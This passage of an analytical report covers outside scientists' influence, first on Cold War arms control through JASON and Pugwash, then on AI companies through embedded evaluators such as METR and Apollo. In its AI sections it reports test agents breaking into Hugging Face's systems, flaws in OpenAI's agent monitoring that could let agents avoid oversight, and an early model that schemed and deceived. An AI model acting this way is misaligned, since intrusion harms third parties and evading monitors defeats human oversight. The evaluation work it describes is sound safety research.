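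Keeping quiet can also let a sponsor misrepresent the advice. In 1989 the Pentagon asked JASON to review Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to defend against missiles with a swarm of small satellites that would ram them. Officials published a summary stating that JASON had "endorsed the concept", and announced a large increase in the programme's budget. Several members, including the chairman, told reporters that this overstated their support and that an enemy could defeat the system cheaply. The officials were furious, and the chairman tried to soften what he had said. The programme ended in 1993, after the Cold War, so it is hard to tell how much the members' comments mattered. The comments protected the group's reputation but strained its relations with the Pentagon.

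### Two attempts to end the arrangement

The first serious threat to JASON's existence came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of its budget and handled its contracts with other agencies. In 2001 or 2002, depending on the source, DARPA's new director told JASON to accept three new members of his choosing. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended its support. After many calls and e-mails, the Secretary of Defense's office asked a more senior research office to look into it, and that office took over the contract.

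Seventeen years later, the same research office, now run by Michael Griffin, tried to end the arrangement with JASON. It had been about to award a new contract, but cancelled the competition on 28 March 2019, two days before the old contract expired. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) said the Pentagon offered to pay for a single study instead, without the structure that let other agencies commission their own studies.

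The NNSA had three JASON studies under way and offered to take over the contract. The transfer needed only Griffin's signature, but he refused, according to the Taipei Times. On 25 April the NNSA kept the group going with a temporary contract of its own. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that members of both parties in Congress protested. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON under a different office.

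Griffin never explained his decision in public. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the department needed fewer studies than it had thought and that the change made economic sense. But JASON cost about $7 million a year, which POGO calculated the Pentagon spent every six minutes, so saving money is not a convincing reason. Palladium suggests that Griffin wanted to stop unwelcome findings from reaching senior officials, and notes that he had clashed with JASON in the 1980s, when he worked on missile defence. JASON had also recently concluded that crickets had probably made the strange noises that some American officials heard in Cuba, when many people suspected a Russian weapon. Palladium's explanation is possible, but it cites nothing from Griffin himself to support it.

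JASON survived both attempts because, unlike the President's Science Advisory Committee, it had more than one customer. When DARPA and then Griffin's office withdrew their support, other officials still wanted JASON's studies, and in 2019 Congress could order the Pentagon to keep paying. The Pentagon still requested no money for the group the following year, so the House added $3 million.

The group is still working. In March 2026 the Pentagon placed an order worth up to $7.0 million for a year of management support, according to the contract-tracking website HigherGov (2026). In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to run the programme after the main contract expired in August. It described JASON as having about 70 members, roughly twice as many as Finkbeiner had reported in 2011. US law requires the NNSA to seek another JASON assessment of plutonium pits by 2030.

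JASON's best-known public study of AI dates from 2017. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reported that the members told the Pentagon AI would mostly add to what people could do. They dismissed fears about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do any task a person can, and thought the subject attracted attention "disproportionate to its size". They were judging a small research field before the rapid progress of the following years, so their conclusion is weak evidence about today's systems. JASON may have studied AI again in secret. The Pentagon's 2021 contract lists space systems, sensors and plutonium aging among the subjects for study. It does not mention AI but leaves room for other technical topics. AI companies' embedded evaluators are a partial counterpart to JASON, because they too depend on the organisation they assess for access.

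## What did Pugwash and other unofficial East-West contacts change?

Unlike JASON, which advised one government, the scientists at the Pugwash conferences tried to influence two rival governments at once, mainly by talking to each other. American participants changed the mind of at least one influential Soviet scientist about missile defence, which may well have helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their part in the test ban of 1963 is harder to establish and was probably smaller. The clearest effects came in the 1980s, when Soviet physicists whom the Americans already knew began advising Mikhail Gorbachev.

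### The manifesto and the first conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far larger than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto he had signed with Einstein and nine others. They warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt, and urged scientists to meet to discuss the danger.

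The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, at the summer home of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes its aims as influencing governments, keeping scientists in touch with each other and educating the public. Scientists came as individuals and talked in private. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, ran the organisation until 1973.

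This was an early example of Track II diplomacy, which is unofficial policy discussion between people from rival countries who do not represent their governments. Its supporters usually expect it to help either because participants may think of solutions that official negotiators could not safely suggest, or because repeated meetings may build enough trust to make an agreement possible. Either way, someone still has to take the result to people in power and they have to act on it.

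Unofficial contacts can also carry messages. In 1967, according to British Pugwash, French participants opened a secret channel to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, with the support of President Johnson and Robert McNamara. McNamara later said the channel laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks.

The Soviet government at first hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda. It controlled who could attend and monitored what they said. Delegates had to do more than repeat official policy to be of any use to the Westerners, but they might lose their places if they strayed too far from it. The supervision also helped the Americans, because it meant their arguments would probably reach Soviet officials.

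Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet delegation, described how information from Pugwash reached the government in a 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes him as saying that the participants knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with them. Millionshchikov also said that Pugwash proposals had contributed to six treaties. He had an obvious interest in praising the conferences, so this list of successes is less reliable than his account of how information reached the government.

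### Eaton and the official history

Much of what people know about the early conferences comes from the organisers, especially Rotblat. Eaton's papers in Cleveland and Rotblat's in Cambridge show that both men deliberately shaped the story.

Eaton had already held conferences at Pugwash in 1955 and 1956, including one with Soviet and Chinese participants. The scientists borrowed much of his format, with private discussions broken up by boat trips and croquet. Eaton saw their meeting as one in a series for thinkers of all kinds. He paid for several of the early conferences, though historians disagree about which ones.

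Eaton also became an embarrassment. In a 1958 television interview he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and he often mentioned the scientists' conferences when he attacked American foreign policy. The Ford Foundation refused to fund the conferences, partly because of his politics. In June 1960, soon after news that Eaton would receive the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize, the committee that ran the conferences decided to loosen its ties with him and to write what it called a true history. Rotblat's official account, published in 1962, traced Pugwash back to the atomic scientists' movement of the 1940s and presented Eaton as one of several possible donors.

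The organisers had also adjusted the official list of participants. The first conference had 23 participants, though histories often say that 22 scientists attended. Rotblat and Russell agreed with Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, to leave him out of the count so that the meeting would look more politically balanced. The official 22 included a lawyer and a psychiatrist. When the committee complained in 1960 that Eaton was distorting the truth, its Soviet member Dmitri Skobeltsyn replied that the organisers were doing the same by advertising conferences of scientists when this was not strictly true.

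The Americans on the committee had a practical reason to break with Eaton, because they would have lost their standing in Washington if officials had seen Pugwash as pro-Soviet. By 1961, senior scientific advisers to the Kennedy administration were taking part in Pugwash. But the break cost the Americans money, and their group's income was only $21,000 in 1964 (Karnofsky 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*).

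Pugwash's claims about its own influence deserve the same caution as any adviser's memoirs. British Pugwash, for example, says that the Biological Weapons Convention "resulted from" cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and a United Nations committee, but does not mention Nixon's 1969 decision to give up US biological weapons.

### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Pugwash's best-known contribution concerned underground tests, the ones that the treaty left out.

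Because underground explosions can look like earthquakes, the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government distrusted American motives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the Americans asked for up to five inspections a year, while *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) says at least eight. American opponents of a test ban also exaggerated how well the Soviets could hide an explosion, claiming that setting it off in a huge cavern could make it look 300 times smaller.

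At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested a way around the dispute. Each country would accept sealed "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. The proposal reached Khrushchev within months, and that December he offered in a letter to Kennedy to accept a few of the stations. But the two leaders still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the following summer their governments settled for a treaty that did not need any.

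The final treaty did not depend on black boxes, because other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside Soviet territory. The idea may still have helped to keep the negotiations going, and the scientists' contacts may have made each government a little less suspicious of the other. According to Karnofsky, Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave Pugwash direct credit for the treaty. Their testimony is good evidence that the negotiators found the conferences useful, but poor evidence that there would have been no treaty without them.

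There were other strong reasons for a ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Von Hippel emphasises public fear of fallout, which grew after a survey in St Louis tested children's teeth for radioactive strontium. Linus Pauling campaigned publicly against the tests. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued against them from inside the programme. Both men estimated the cancers and genetic damage that radioactive carbon from the tests would cause over thousands of years. Khrushchev ignored Sakharov's pleas for fewer large tests, and Sakharov later became a dissident.

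### Two arguments against missile defence

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. By the early 1960s, some of the American scientists and strategists who had worked out a common theory of arms control thought that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely. Many Soviet scientists expected the opposite, as most people would.

The first argument was that defences would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack if 100 of its warheads would reach the enemy. The enemy then builds 64 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead at best. The first country can cancel out the system by adding 64 warheads, and it will probably add at least that many because it has to plan for every interceptor working. If it adds 64 and half the interceptors miss, 132 warheads will get through instead of 100, leaving the country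 that built the defence in more danger than before.

The figure of 64 comes from the interceptors that the Soviet Union started to deploy around Moscow in 1962–63, which eventually reached that number. Von Hippel says the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its forces. The Americans had other uses for these missiles, such as attacking more targets, so the Moscow system was probably not the only cause.

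The second argument was that defences would make striking first more tempting in a crisis. Imagine two countries each have 1,000 warheads and 200 perfect interceptors. If one fires all its warheads, 800 get through. But if the other strikes first and destroys 850 of those warheads on the ground, only 150 are left for the reply, and the interceptors can stop them all. Each government would then have a reason to attack before the other did, even if neither wanted a war.

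This reasoning was unfamiliar in Moscow. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and they saw nothing threatening about shooting down missiles. When McNamara put the American case to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it.

### How Millionshchikov changed his mind

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. By the end of that year he had privately adopted the American view. He did not say so publicly until a conference in Sochi in 1969, a month before the two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

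British Pugwash says that he changed his mind during a Pugwash meeting. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited smaller, informal meetings in between. But those meetings might never have happened without Pugwash, because Soviet and American scientists had had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy before 1957.

The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group was the most important of the smaller forums. It met between 1961 and 1975, often after Pugwash conferences, and Millionshchikov and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired it. Because the group was small, the Americans could return to the same objections several times. They could also explain why limits on defences would benefit the Soviet Union, whereas the American articles that Soviet scientists could read at home were mostly about American security.

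Millionshchikov's change of position is the best-supported step in the argument for Pugwash's influence, because his earlier position is on record and witnesses could describe the change. Soviet scientists might eventually have turned against missile defence without the meetings. A few Soviet citizens who never attended did, after reading American arguments and thinking about the technology, but they were unusually independent of official opinion.

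### Did Soviet leaders need persuading?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that the Soviet scientists took what they had learned to the few people who decided arms control policy, including Kosygin and Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. A *Physics Today* review calls the book a powerful argument that movements like theirs could influence even a rigid, totalitarian state.

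The Soviet participants certainly had ways to reach their political leaders. Some knew the leaders or members of the government's arms control commission, and their superiors at the Academy of Sciences were close to the leadership. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group. One of the Soviet participants in Pugwash was also a KGB agent, who may have reported directly to the leadership.

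There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told the leaders or how the leaders reacted. When Soviet officials later adopted the American argument about stability, they may have believed it or may have been using language they knew would please the Americans.

Brezhnev and Kosygin may also have had enough reasons of their own to sign the treaty, even if Millionshchikov had never changed his mind. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. If they already thought that missile defences would not work, they had little to lose from a treaty. They could also have learned the argument about stability from American officials before and during SALT.

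Evangelista thinks Moscow was still optimistic enough about the technology for the scientists' warnings to matter. The evidence does not settle whether he is right, but scientists could have played a role even if Soviet leaders had already lost faith in it. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that the Americans told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that a determined enemy could defeat such defences. If Soviet scientists passed that on, they could have influenced the decision without convincing anyone that defences were dangerous. But the leaders could also have learned it from the failures of their own projects.

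The treaty also needed American support, and two explanations for that support don't depend on Pugwash. Public protests and critics such as Bethe and Garwin had turned much of Congress against the American system, and von Hippel argues that this forced Nixon to trade it for limits on the Soviet one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a broader explanation, in which Nixon's administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

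The 1972 treaty limited each country to two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. Soviet policy had moved a long way from Kosygin's answer in 1967, towards advice that had been reaching Moscow for several years. The advice therefore does well on the first three tests, though historians have to infer that it reached the leaders. It is less clear that the decision depended on it. The Soviet government already wanted an agreement, and the scientists probably made it more willing to accept strict limits on defences.

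Historians who have studied the subject most closely are also cautious. Rubinson notes that the meetings were private and that Pugwash has no institutional archive. Kubbig (1998) examined neglected sources on the conferences and the study group and found evidence that they were valuable as a forum but also limited. After reading Rubinson's review, Karnofsky thought Pugwash had a strong claim to have influenced both treaties, but said he had not seen a detailed study of either case.

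The ABM Treaty probably slowed the arms race less than the scientists had hoped. Neither country was about to build a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. But the treaty and SALT's first limits on offensive missiles, which the two governments signed at the same time, made later negotiations easier.

### Velikhov and Gorbachev

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were bad again by the early 1980s. President Reagan was expanding American nuclear forces, and in 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space that critics called Star Wars.

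Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, had worked on high-powered lasers and had helped review Soviet proposals for similar defences. After Reagan's speech he set up a committee of Soviet scientists to work with Americans on arms control. Its main American partner was the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired. Velikhov also led the Soviet side of a separate dialogue, begun in 1981, with the US National Academy of Sciences.

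In December 1984 party officials asked Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a visit to Britain. Gorbachev took power three months later, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. Years of meetings had prepared the Americans for this opportunity, but they could not have predicted it. In an interview in the Program on Science and Global Security's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel said that they had hoped their Soviet colleagues were influential but had not known, and that they had never heard of Gorbachev.

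Gorbachev announced his first major arms control initiative on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and hoped that the United States would do the same. It is not clear that Velikhov or anyone else suggested this to him. Khrushchev had tried the same thing in 1958 and Eisenhower had joined him after five months, but Reagan did not stop American testing.

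### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov's role in the next step is much better documented. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, he proposed that scientists set up their own privately funded network to detect nuclear explosions. Von Hippel offered to look for Western partners.

The physicist Thomas Cochran was working on a similar plan at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed joint seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up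 three stations around the Soviet test site.

They used instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally studied, which was useful for detecting small nuclear tests. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, a distant earthquake dominated the trace at low frequencies, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stood out clearly at higher ones.

Scientists had suggested unmanned stations in 1962 because the Soviet government would not accept many foreign inspectors. In 1986 it allowed Americans to install instruments about 200 kilometres from its main test site. Gorbachev's policy of openness made this possible, but scientists, not Gorbachev, proposed the seismic stations, and Velikhov's standing got them approved within days. The project would very probably not have happened that year without the scientists.

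The seismologists' work had less effect on American policy, at least at first. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviets held back too. The Senate did not agree, and Gorbachev's moratorium lapsed early the next year. In 1992 Congress passed a law that halted American testing and required the government to negotiate a complete ban. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is hard to say how much credit the seismologists deserve.

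### Missile cuts and Star Wars

Gorbachev also had to decide how to respond to SDI. In several studies led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's committee advised against building a Soviet version and recommended cheap ways to defeat the American one. Gorbachev did not try to match Reagan's programme. He might have made the same choice without the committee, because Soviet scientists had found serious weaknesses in space defences before 1983 and the economy was a strong reason to avoid the expense.

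A second question was whether the Soviet Union should refuse missile cuts until Reagan gave up SDI. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, argued in Moscow in April 1985 that the Soviets did not need a promise from Reagan first. If both countries started to cut their missiles, he said, Americans would lose interest in paying for SDI.

Gorbachev did not take this advice at first. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he insisted on limits to SDI as a condition for missile cuts, and he and Reagan left without an agreement. That December he released Sakharov from internal exile, and in February 1987 Sakharov told an international forum in Moscow that missile cuts should not depend on SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them.

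The decision closely matched what Stone and Sakharov had recommended, and its timing suggests that they influenced it. But Gorbachev had heard the argument long before he acted on it, and the failure at Reykjavik gave him a new reason to reconsider. Sagdeev's studies may have mattered more than the argument about American politics, because a country that can defeat a defence cheaply has less reason to bargain over it.

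Rubinson suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s. According to Karnofsky, Rubinson reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, including Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev may have said this partly out of politeness, and Velikhov also knew Americans through other groups. The seismic stations are stronger evidence, because there are records of who proposed them and when the government agreed.

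Soviet scientists could influence policy partly because so few people made it. Evangelista says these scientists had privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) argues that the Soviet system's opening after 1989 let supporters of disarmament campaign more freely but reduced their influence on policy.

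Even so, one of the clearest successes came in October 1991, at a workshop in Washington for American and Soviet scientists. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist who was the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from surplus Soviet warheads and selling it to American power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's atomic energy minister. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, which supplied about half the fuel for American reactors and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. Someone else might have thought of the scheme, but Neff proposed it directly to an official who could act on it, when his government badly needed the money.

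## What have outside scientists changed in AI development so far?

Outside scientists have persuaded AI companies to fix particular flaws in their safeguards, sometimes within days. They have had much less visible effect on larger decisions. By late November 2026, there was no clear public case of an outsider's finding stopping or delaying a major training run, and the few cases involving a release are hard to interpret.

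Most of the evidence comes from evaluators, who test AI models and the measures meant to keep them under control. Some have recently become embedded evaluators, who work inside a company to assess risk and have access to some or all of the information its staff have.

### Access at the end of 2026

Companies used to give evaluators a model to test and little else. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, got more access in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored the models. The companies then approved which of that information METR could disclose.

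In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR published the findings in late August. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

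Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are the most detailed of the four.

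| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, training results and partly trained models, for four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
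| Employees | Can share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Only those OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others | Terms do not mention interviews |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can criticise publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

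METR has also agreed to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. In November, the two had only a preliminary agreement on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find problems during training, but it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

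The two companies differ most in how evaluators may deal with employees. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or the gap showed up in records Apollo was allowed to see. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its own conclusions.

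Anthropic offers looser terms, but only to METR. The company describes three tiers of access in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, since a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds.

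Both companies also choose who evaluates them. OpenAI can even screen the individual Transluce staff, whereas JASON's own leaders chose its members.

### Altman's promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access it had negotiated was not comparable to this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff mattered because they show evaluators what they have missed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would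 investigate.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. One of its managers said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They could also ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz accepted that this might be true, but noted that the company had not mentioned Altman's pledge.

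OpenAI had not kept the promise, as its words would ordinarily be understood, by the end of November. It may still do so, since it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. It also has reason to be cautious, because AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic faced the same risk and handled it by keeping a few subjects off limits, so OpenAI could probably have offered more.

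The evaluators may have improved Anthropic's terms. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open. METR and Anthropic had been negotiating for some time, so the proposal alone cannot explain the result. But METR was in a strong position because Amodei had already publicly promised access.

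### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Like Szilard, they were project scientists.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

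OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They did not say what information the three had shared or who had received it.

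The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and the three said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three had been warning colleagues that new model designs could make it harder to monitor an AI's reasoning, and Korbak believed he was fired for this.

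Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence and disappearing messages could indicate either a leak or ordinary caution about privacy. The dispute seems to be about model architecture, which even Anthropic, the more open of the two companies, considers too valuable to share with METR.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. The effect on their former colleagues could still be serious, because evaluators depend heavily on what employees choose to tell them, and an OpenAI researcher who has seen what happened to Korbak may say less even in an approved conversation. The Oppenheimer case had given advisers a similar reason to be careful.

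### Safeguards, training and release

The best-documented change at a company came from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. The researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid oversight. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

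The pilot does well on all four tests. The findings went to OpenAI, which ran the system and was still expanding it, and OpenAI said it had made the repairs. OpenAI might have found some of the flaws without help, but probably not all of them so soon. The main uncertainty is whether the repairs worked, because METR and Redwood had not checked them. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they were not free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from that summary.

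This kind of advice is easy to accept. OpenAI already wanted its monitoring to work, and fixing a flaw did not require the company to give up a model or fall behind a competitor.

METR's work at Anthropic raised the question of how much AI was speeding up AI development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February report on the risks from its models that covered automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about risk.

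In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On the same day METR published the results of an 11-week investigation, in which it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

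Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

METR's findings reached people with authority. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day of publication. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report from Anthropic and new safety measures in the following weeks.

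Outside scientists came too late to affect the models METR had studied. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR's findings could influence the next one, but McCandlish did not announce that Anthropic would slow or change any training run because of them. If Anthropic later does, the fourth test will be difficult to apply because McCandlish agrees with METR. The investigation may have persuaded him, or he may have held the same view all along because he had the same data.

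Other experts cannot easily check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the conclusions harder to verify, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is fair, but also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Other physicists could check the MAUD estimates, but a legislator who wants to act on METR's report has to take much of it on trust.

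The closest an outsider has come to changing a release was in 2025, when Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic did not release that version. It released a later one in which it said it had largely dealt with the problem, and recorded Apollo's advice in the system card, the technical report it published with the model. But Anthropic's staff had noticed similar behaviour themselves, and early versions normally change before release, so Apollo may have made little difference.

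In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI took the more drastic step of scrapping the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company cited safety concerns. Those concerns came from internal tests, so the decision is not evidence of outside influence, although outside criticism over the summer may have made OpenAI more cautious.

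### Testing by governments

Government scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test companies' models under voluntary agreements, but they have no authority over what a company builds or sells.

Outside scientists' findings have led to quick repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI had been working with the company for more than a year, and this long preparation allowed OpenAI to act on the findings very quickly.

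AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed how it enforced its policies, made engineering changes and retrained models. Outsiders have therefore affected training in a narrow sense, by helping OpenAI correct a model's behaviour. Nothing in the available evidence suggests that they influenced whether the company trained a model or how powerful it was. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, in a post meant to show that the partnerships were working.

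The results of classified tests are harder to assess. The United States has such tests under Executive Order 14409, and people outside government will not normally learn what the testers found or whether a company changed anything in response. As with the secret reports of the President's Science Advisory Committee, we can infer little about influence from the lack of a public success.

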